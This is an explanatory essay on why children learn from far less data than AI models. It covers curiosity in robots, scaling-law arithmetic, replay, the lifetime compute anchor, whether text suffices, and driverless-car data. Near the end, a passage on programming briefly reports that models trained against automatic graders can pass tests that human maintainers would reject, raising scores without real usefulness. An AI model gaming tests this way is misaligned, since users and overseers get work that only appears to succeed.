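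Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, tested the effect of curiosity on a simulated robot with two wheels, an arm, a camera and a sense of touch. It had to obey commands such as "push red pillar left". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes made 180 possible commands, and the robot trained on 60 of them. At each step, its reward was

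*r* + *ηK* + *αH*,

where *r* is the reward for carrying out the command. *K* measures how much the latest observation changed the robot's internal estimate of its situation, so a high *K* means that the robot has learned something. *H* measures how random its movements are, and *η* and *α* set the weight of each term.

Curious robots carried out 85% of the commands they had never trained on, and robots without curiosity did significantly worse. *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, published by the team's own institute, OIST in Okinawa, reports that curiosity halved the training time. OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026) adds that curiosity helped most with complex actions such as pushing. Halfway through training, the robots often knocked things over, though their only reward was what they learned from it.

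A larger vocabulary also helped. When there were only 48 possible commands, and training again used a third of them, robots succeeded at 25% of the new ones. Tinker and colleagues suggest that the number of examples a learner needs may grow with the number of words, here 17, and not with the number of combinations. If that held for a whole language, a child would need far less data, but they have tested it only on these tiny vocabularies.

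The robot itself used a lot of training data. It trained for 60,000 rounds, or about 1,000 per command if each round used one command. Whenever it carried out a command by accident, a voice told it which one, and few toddlers get such thorough feedback. Tani, who leads the group, says the robots do not think like children.

The evidence that social learning explains the difference is weaker still. Developers make models far more useful by training them on people's reactions to their answers, which Frank sees as a point in favour of interaction. But this training comes after pretraining on trillions of tokens, so it doesn't show that interaction can replace all that text. In the BabyLM Challenge, feedback from a larger model was a poor substitute for more text. Tsimane children also learn to talk even though people speak to them directly very little.

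### The size of the brain

Larger networks learn more from the same amount of text. The human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, and the essay in reply to Byrnes estimates that one of the largest models has ten trillion parameters. If a synapse is equivalent to a parameter, the brain is 15 times as large.

A scaling law shows how much data this could save. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

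*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ.

Here *L* is the average penalty per token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the penalty that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants. Hoffmann's team found that *a* is about 0.34 and *b* about 0.28. The team named its model Chinchilla.

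The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore make the model 1% larger by using 1% less data. That lowers the size term by *a* per cent and raises the data term by *b* per cent. At the best possible split, the two changes cancel out:

*a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ.

The size term is then *b*/*a* times the data term. If the model becomes infinitely large, the size term disappears. The data term can grow by a factor of 1 + *b*/*a* before the total penalty is back where it was. Since the data term is proportional to 1/*D*ᵇ, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

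(1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*).

With Hoffmann's constants, this is about 8.5. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit and got 0.35 for *a* and 0.37 for *b*, which gives about 7. Patel rounds the result to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve from current models.

Making a network 15 times as large reduces the data it needs by only a factor of about four. A synapse may be worth more than one parameter, since in 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron. That hardly matters here, because even an infinitely large brain would reduce the data needed by no more than a factor of 8.5. According to the formula, an infinitely large model trained on the 210 million words of Patel's 18-year-old would only match an ordinary model trained on about two billion tokens.

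The limit of 8.5 applies only to models with the best split between size and data. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the best split would use, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with eight billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula implies that an infinitely large model could match it with 55 times less data using Hoffmann's constants, or about 170 times less using Besiroglu's. Small models may therefore need much of their data because they are small. The essay makes this argument about self-driving cars. One of Tesla's onboard computers has room for about 32 billion parameters, so its software may need billions of miles of driving data to make up for its small size.

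The formula also assumes that a model is trained on each token only once, so it overestimates how well a huge network will perform if it trains repeatedly on a child's few hundred million words and memorises them.

The calculation also applies the formula far outside the range of models it was fitted to. Hoffmann's largest models had about 16 billion parameters, and the brain has nearly 10,000 times as many synapses. A different way of learning could also have different constants. The calculation shows that making today's models larger won't close the gap in data use, but it doesn't show that the brain's size is unimportant to how it learns.

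### Replay and planning

A learner can get more out of an experience by going over it again, or by imagining what would have happened after a different choice. In AI, this usually means training a world model and letting the program practise inside it. Programs that learn without one can need vast amounts of practice. According to the essay's calculations, DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II from about 18 years of recorded human games and 13,300 years of playing against itself.

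The essay also describes two programs that learned from much less data. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a video game, uses it to look several moves ahead, and re-evaluates old games as it improves. It played the equivalent of two hours on each of 26 Atari games. Its median score was 1.29, on a scale where 1 is the human score. It beat people on 15 of the games, mostly those with fast action and frequent points. On Private Eye, which requires long exploration for rare rewards, it scored 100, while people scored about 70,000.

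Dreamer 4 learned from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the building game Minecraft, then practised only in its own simulation of the game. It was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the actual game during training, and it did better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data. Only 100 of the 2,500 hours needed to include a record of which keys the players pressed.

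The gains are smaller for text. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. In a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model learned to write new documents related to those in its training set, then trained on both. This achieved up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought.

Byrnes objects that none of this explains the human advantage. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games and could have simulated the rest, Byrnes would still consider 40 million the important number, because people get good at a game without playing millions of games in their heads. Someone replaying a memory is also not paying attention to anything new, so replay takes the place of other experience.

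The objection is weaker for sleep, when there is little else to attend to. For every hour of new speech, the learning agent in the First 1,000 Days project had to process at least 25 hours of speech. At that rate, a toddler who heard eight hours of speech in a day would have to replay 200 hours at night. Fitting that into 13 hours of sleep would mean replaying speech at about 15 times normal speed all night. Recordings from rats show replay at up to about 20 times normal speed, but only in short bursts. Children could benefit from some replay, but they probably can't do as much of it as the agent needed.

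Byrnes's objection also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer who is short of data would consider learning from 100 real games and 40 million imagined ones a great success. But replay helps a psychologist explain why people learn so quickly only if people do a similar amount of it.

### A different way of learning

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a learning method that nobody has discovered yet. He agrees that a teenager's driving lessons build on years of other experience, but points out that no known general program could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay replies that some pieces are missing but will probably resemble current methods. It gives a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

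A better method could greatly reduce the amount of data needed. With *b* at 0.28, cutting the data term of the scaling law to a tenth takes about 3,700 times as much data. If a new method doubled *b*, the same cut would take only 61 times as much.

The measured effects don't explain the full difference. In the largest measured effect of size, it reduces the data needed 8.5-fold. Repeated text reduces it about fourfold, curiosity twofold, and the prior from cellular automata about 1.5-fold. If these effects were independent and all applied to language, together they would reduce it about 100-fold. That is within the low estimate of 50 to 200, but it leaves a factor of more than 1,000 unexplained in the comparison with a large model's whole training set. Evolved priors, an unknown method, and the fact that models learn many things that no child does could each explain much of the rest.

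| Explanation | Possible size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved priors | Unknown; about 20-fold in networks on similar tasks | High that they help, low on the size |
| Knowledge from earlier learning | At least 11-fold in a video game | High for new tasks, but it can't explain the earliest learning |
| Innate rewards | Unknown | Low |
| Other senses | Small for grammar, probably large for physical knowledge | Moderate |
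| Choosing what to learn | About twofold in a simulated robot, much more in principle | Low |
| Social interaction | Unknown | Low |
| Brain size | About fourfold, and at most 7 to 8.5 | Moderate, since it depends on extrapolation |
| Replay and planning | About fourfold for text, up to 100-fold in a game | High for machines, low for children |
| An undiscovered learning method | Could cover most of what remains | Low |

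## Arguments from the human timeline to the data and time AI would need

Researchers who agree that children learn from little data draw opposite conclusions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could learn and do the intellectual work people do. Some infer that AGI will take decades, and others that it could be built with few resources. The table lists five of these arguments.

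| Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| People need about twenty years to reach adult competence, and machines gain experience at about the same rate | AGI will need about twenty years of training |
| A brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up, and known training methods are nearly as efficient as the brain | Training AGI takes about 10²⁴ operations, or somewhat more |
| Nobody writes down most of common sense, and a model cannot learn what its data leave out | Training on text will never produce human-level intelligence |
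| The brain learns from far less data than a language model, and a machine could learn the way the brain does | AGI could need far less data than today's models |
| Developers train a model once and use it billions of times, and most valuable work consists of common tasks | It hardly matters how much data training takes |

### Calendar time and experience

A 20-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours. Even if a machine needed as much experience, it could take it in faster than a child does. A person reading 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day would need about two million years to read DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens. Developers train models on that much text in months. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

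Experience in the physical world is harder to speed up, but many learners can share it. Suppose that 1,000 robots work around the clock in 1,000 different homes, and one network learns from all of them. Together they collect 100,000 hours of experience in 100 hours, or about four days. This is the best case, because some things have to be learned in order. A robot that cannot yet grip a spoon cannot practise cooking. If *S* hours of experience must come one after another and *N* learners can share the rest, the time needed is

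*S* + (100,000 − *S*)/*N* hours.

| Share of experience that must come in order | One learner | 1,000 learners | A million learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 years | 4.2 days | 6 minutes |
| 1% | 11.4 years | 46 days | 42 days |
| 10% | 11.4 years | 420 days | 417 days |

Adding learners beyond the first thousand makes little difference unless almost nothing has to be learned in sequence. Running the learners faster still helps, and simulating them at 100 times real time would cut the 46 days to 11 hours. The robots also need varied experience, since 1,000 robots in identical kitchens would mostly learn the same things.

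Nobody knows how much of a person's experience has to happen in sequence. In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes imagines ten copies of a model with the abilities of an eight-year-old. One reads about trucks, another watches a baking show and a third builds a sandcastle. He asks whether developers could combine what the ten copies learned into one model that is as good as a model that had done everything in turn. He expects combining their learning to help, but does not know whether it could cut the time needed for thirty years of experience to fifteen years or to two.

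Existing networks learn well from experience gathered in parallel. AlphaZero trained in a few hours by playing many games at once. A comment on Byrnes's post cites a 2021 experiment by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, who trained an image network with 3,000 large updates instead of 117,000 small ones. Byrnes estimates that if a brain-like method could run in parallel as well as AlphaStar did, thirty years of experience would take about 140 days.

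Some feedback cannot come any faster, even with more copies of an AI. A thousand copies of a medical AI could follow a thousand groups of patients, but none of them could find out in less than five years whether a new treatment improves five-year survival. Records of past patients can remove this wait only for older treatments. Similarly, if a company needs three rounds of trial and error to improve a product, and customers take six months to respond to each, it needs 18 months however many copies it runs.

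Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most work is like this. In his view, AI can become good at most tasks only by practising them in the real world, because the necessary data do not exist yet. For example, nobody can simulate what customers will want if the customers themselves do not know until they have to choose. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that an AI that learned more efficiently would need no more examples than a person does, and that developers could gather these in a few months. That seems plausible for tasks with quick feedback, such as assembling furniture, but not for tasks whose results take years to appear.

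The twenty years a person takes to grow up are therefore a poor guide to how long training a machine would take. A machine could get through the same amount of experience in days or months if most of it can be shared, but a single slow experiment could take longer than a childhood.

### The lifetime anchor

Another approach is to count the brain's computation instead of its years. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that could raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to about 30%. One of her six estimates, the lifetime anchor, starts from the computation that a brain performs while growing up. Joseph Carlsmith had concluded in a report for Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. Cotra multiplied this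 by a billion seconds:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

She used a billion seconds, or about 32 years, because she counted up to the age when people are most productive. Twenty years would give 6.3 × 10²³ operations, and counting only waking hours would give 3.6 × 10²³. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about how many operations the brain performs per second. Carlsmith's estimates for signalling between neurons range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would put the total for 32 years between 10²² and 10²⁶.

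Cotra set the middle of her estimate at 10²⁷ operations, about 1,000 times more than 10²⁴, partly because models already needed so much more data than people. She estimated that GPT-3 had been trained on as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. She also noted that babies may be born with useful priors that a machine would have to acquire.

Developers have since passed both figures. The table's total for GPT-3 is calculated from the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain it. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives the figure for GPT-4, and Epoch AI's overview of its research gives the one for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* gives the 2026 figure, which is an outsider's estimate, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

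| Training run | Operations | Multiple of the lifetime anchor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| Google's PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| A leading model of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,300 |

The comparison understates the change, because Cotra's estimates assumed the training methods of 2020. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at her forecast, better methods have made each operation about three times as productive every year, or about 700 times as productive over six years. The leading run of 2026 would then be equivalent to nearly 10³⁰ operations by 2020 standards, about a million times the lifetime anchor.

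PaLM could explain jokes, but it was far less capable than a competent adult, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. Cotra had expected this. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% in her forecast, according to Byrnes's post. She argued that if the anchor were right, companies could already have afforded to train transformative AI, but none had done so.

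By 2025, developers had trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the top of Carlsmith's range. If his range is right, too little training computation can no longer be the main reason a model lacks a human ability. The main reason must be how the model learns, what data it gets, or what it starts with. Nobody knows how to build a machine that learns as the brain does, but the lifetime anchor may still be a good estimate of the computation such a machine would need.

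### Whether text is enough

LeCun compared a child's visual input with a text corpus because he thinks text leaves out most of what people know about the world. In their 2022 essay *AI and the Limits of Language*, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that a system trained only on language would never approximate human intelligence.

In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that year, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, GPT-4 could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object.

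Text can convey a fact without stating it. A story in which someone bumps a table and spills the coffee makes sense only if things on a table move with it. Cyc's staff wrote such knowledge down by hand, but a network trained to predict the next word can learn it from text, because knowing what the writer took for granted makes the next word easier to predict.

Mathematics shows how far models trained mainly on text can go. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). The three withdrawn papers contained a sign error. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem, according to the blog post *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace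 problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every linear transformation of a space with infinitely many dimensions keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. An internal model at Anthropic constructed one that does not.

These results rule out the idea that a machine needs a childhood of seeing and touching to reason at an expert level. They are weaker evidence about physical common sense, because a mathematical proof is itself a text. Reed argues that models do best where the text is the work, as in mathematics and programming. For most other jobs, the training data contain descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work. He gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which writes well about strategy in the card game Dominion but is not very good at playing it.

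Controlling a body tests LeCun's claim more directly. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, which required some knowledge of bodies and objects. But it failed in the other 39, and a simulated body is easier to control than a real one.

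Today's models also learn from pictures, so neither result shows what text alone can do. LeCun was wrong about his own example, and his claim that text could never be enough now looks too strong. The weaker claim that text is an inefficient way to learn physical skills still has good support. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel notes that a person can learn to operate a humanoid robot or a robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but their robots still cannot do complex, open-ended work.

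### The brain as proof that less data can suffice

People reach adult competence after hearing or reading at most a few hundred million words. The brain is a physical system, so at least one way of learning needs far less language than today's models use. This is the strongest of the five arguments, though a machine that used the brain's method without its evolved priors might need more data than a person. The argument also does not show how much computation such a method would take or when anyone will find it.

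Byrnes thinks the method will need very little computing power. His *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* gives 10¹⁴ operations a second as a "very conservative upper bound" for AGI. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³. He has guessed that one such card would be enough to train and run AGI.

At that bound, a billion seconds of learning takes 10²³ operations. One card would need about 38 years, and a hundred cards would need about 140 days. Memory could be a bigger obstacle than speed. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times the card's 24 gigabytes. For Byrnes's guess to be right, the method would therefore have to use far less memory than a direct copy of the brain.

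He expects large savings for two reasons. First, he thinks Cotra counted the inefficiency of computers twice. He estimates that simulating a brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 200 kilowatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. The 10¹⁵ figure therefore already includes a 10,000-fold energy disadvantage, and he sees no reason to multiply it by another thousand.

Second, a programmer who understands what a circuit does need not simulate its parts. Some groups of neurons produce a steady rhythm by passing a signal around in a loop. A computer can simulate thirty such neurons and all their connections, or it can calculate the same rhythm with one line of code,

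*y* = sin(*ωt* + *φ*),

where *ω* sets the speed of the rhythm and *φ* its starting point. If much of the brain could be simplified like this, a machine might need less computation than Carlsmith estimated. But the example is a favourable one, because engineers already know what the circuit does. Nobody can yet write such a line for the parts of the brain that learn common sense.

Byrnes's forecast depends on several assumptions, which he says he does not exactly believe. Two of them are that human intelligence relies on a learning method very different from today's networks, and that people can understand this method and will eventually find it. Under these assumptions, he thinks there is at least a one in four chance that developers would need less than ten years to turn the discovery into AGI and that training it would cost under 10 million dollars.

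Yarrow Bouchard starts from the same gap in knowledge and concludes that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists data efficiency as one of six basic problems, along with hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard thinks researchers are unlikely to solve them all soon. Beyond ten years, Bouchard considers it impossible to say whether AGI is 30 or 120 years away.

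Bouchard also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems. That is hard to reconcile with their mathematical discoveries, which required planning and applying what they had learned to unsolved problems. Other kinds of network have made progress too. The Zero-shot World Model, for example, learned to judge depth and find objects from 132 hours of one child's video. Bouchard's case is stronger on continual learning, because a model's parameters are still fixed after training.

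Byrnes has pointed out that his view and Bouchard's are compatible, because a method can need few resources to run and still take a long time to find.

The LessWrong reply to Byrnes disputes the premise he shares with Bouchard, that today's methods lack something fundamental. It argues that most of the gap between human and machine data needs comes from unfair comparisons, and that known ingredients such as world models, replay, synthetic data and larger networks can close most of the rest. These save data by using more computation on each example, so the reply expects training AGI to require at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best gaming card. If so, governments could still limit who trains AGI by controlling access to large computers, which would be hard if a few gaming cards were enough.

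The effects measured so far support only part of this reply, because they don't explain most of the difference between a person's language input and a model's whole training set.

AI itself might find a better learning method. Patel says the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers make learning more efficient. Forethought thinks this could work inside a data centre, because a good learning method usually carries over to new subjects. The same method mastered both chess and Go, and engineers now use the transformer, originally designed for text, for sound and images too. Reed doubts that the automated researchers could tell which of two methods was better without testing both on a wide range of real problems.

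Forethought also notes that a model that learns inefficiently might be worse at using a technique it has invented than at using the methods that technique replaced. Models are good at AI research partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use today's techniques, and a new technique would have no such material. Forethought expects this to slow progress for a while but not to stop it.

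### Training once and using the result everywhere

Patel also argues that developers may be able to automate a great deal of work without a more efficient method. Educating a person produces one worker, who can do one job at a time, whereas developers can train a model once and run copies of it in billions of sessions. Nobody would pay to train a programmer who had to read every public program on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming competent, but training a model this way is worth the cost because so many copies can use what it learned.

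The saving from training a model once depends on how common the task is. Suppose that teaching a model one new skill costs 10 million dollars. If customers use the skill 10 million times, it costs a dollar per use. If they need it only 100 times, it costs 100,000 dollars per use, and teaching a person would be cheaper.

Patel accepts this limit. Some jobs consist mostly of predictable tasks, but others bring daily problems unlike anything in the training data. He puts software engineering in the second group, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote. He expects AI to make these engineers more useful.

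Adding skills one at a time can also be slow. Reed says that at Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI, one engineer spends about a week correcting a single failure. He thinks this suggests that training on one task still helps little with other tasks. He also argues that even a large improvement in efficiency doesn't help if no data exist for a task.

A model can learn many rare tasks from its prompt if someone has described them well, but not tasks where the worker has to discover what matters by trying.

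Training also works best when a computer can check the result. Anthropic's researchers could run a formal version of the invariant subspace proof through proof checkers, and a developer can use such checks to reward a model millions of times. No comparable check exists for whether a new school policy is wise. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations.

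The difference exists even within programming. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders had accepted. A program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, so a model that learns only from the tests can improve its score without becoming as useful as the score suggests.

The LessWrong reply argues that AI could automate most jobs quickly even if it always needed 100 times as much data as people. On this view, people would keep an advantage only in work that changes faster than developers can retrain a model, and where collecting the data would cost more than paying wages. How much work this includes depends on how often ordinary jobs produce something new.

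### Learning to drive

Driving shows how these arguments apply to a single skill. According to Patel, a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. By 16, the same teenager has spent about 81,000 waking hours learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The driving practice is about 0.025% of that time.

Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's life. Tesla's mileage allows a rough check. According to the LessWrong reply, Tesla's software has driven about 10 billion miles under customers' supervision. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or about 4,000 times as long as the teenager has been awake.

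Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. At 20 miles an hour, that comes to 13.5 million hours, or about 170 times the teenager's waking life. The ratio is below Patel's range, but it leaves out the billions of miles Waymo has driven in simulation. Road miles are also an imperfect measure of training data, since most may be uneventful and of little use for training.

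The teenager and the software also reach different levels of skill. Per mile, American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes as older drivers, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). Twenty hours of practice are enough to reach a beginner's level, but nobody knows how much data software would need to reach that level.

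Waymo's cars can share what they learn, as the 1,000 robots did. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would need 20,000 years to cover 270 million miles. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so it can spread the cost of training over many trips. Patel's argument that inefficient training can still be worthwhile seems right for ordinary city driving.

Unusual situations are harder for driverless cars. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year but continued service on city streets. By the end of November, it had issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo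 Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

Most new drivers have never seen police cars hold back traffic on a freeway, but they can work out that the officers want everyone to stay behind them, because they learned to read other people's intentions long before they learned to drive. Waymo can collect examples of this situation, train its software on them and update every car at once. But until the software can infer what people want in unfamiliar situations, Waymo will discover some problems only when a car makes a mistake on the road.
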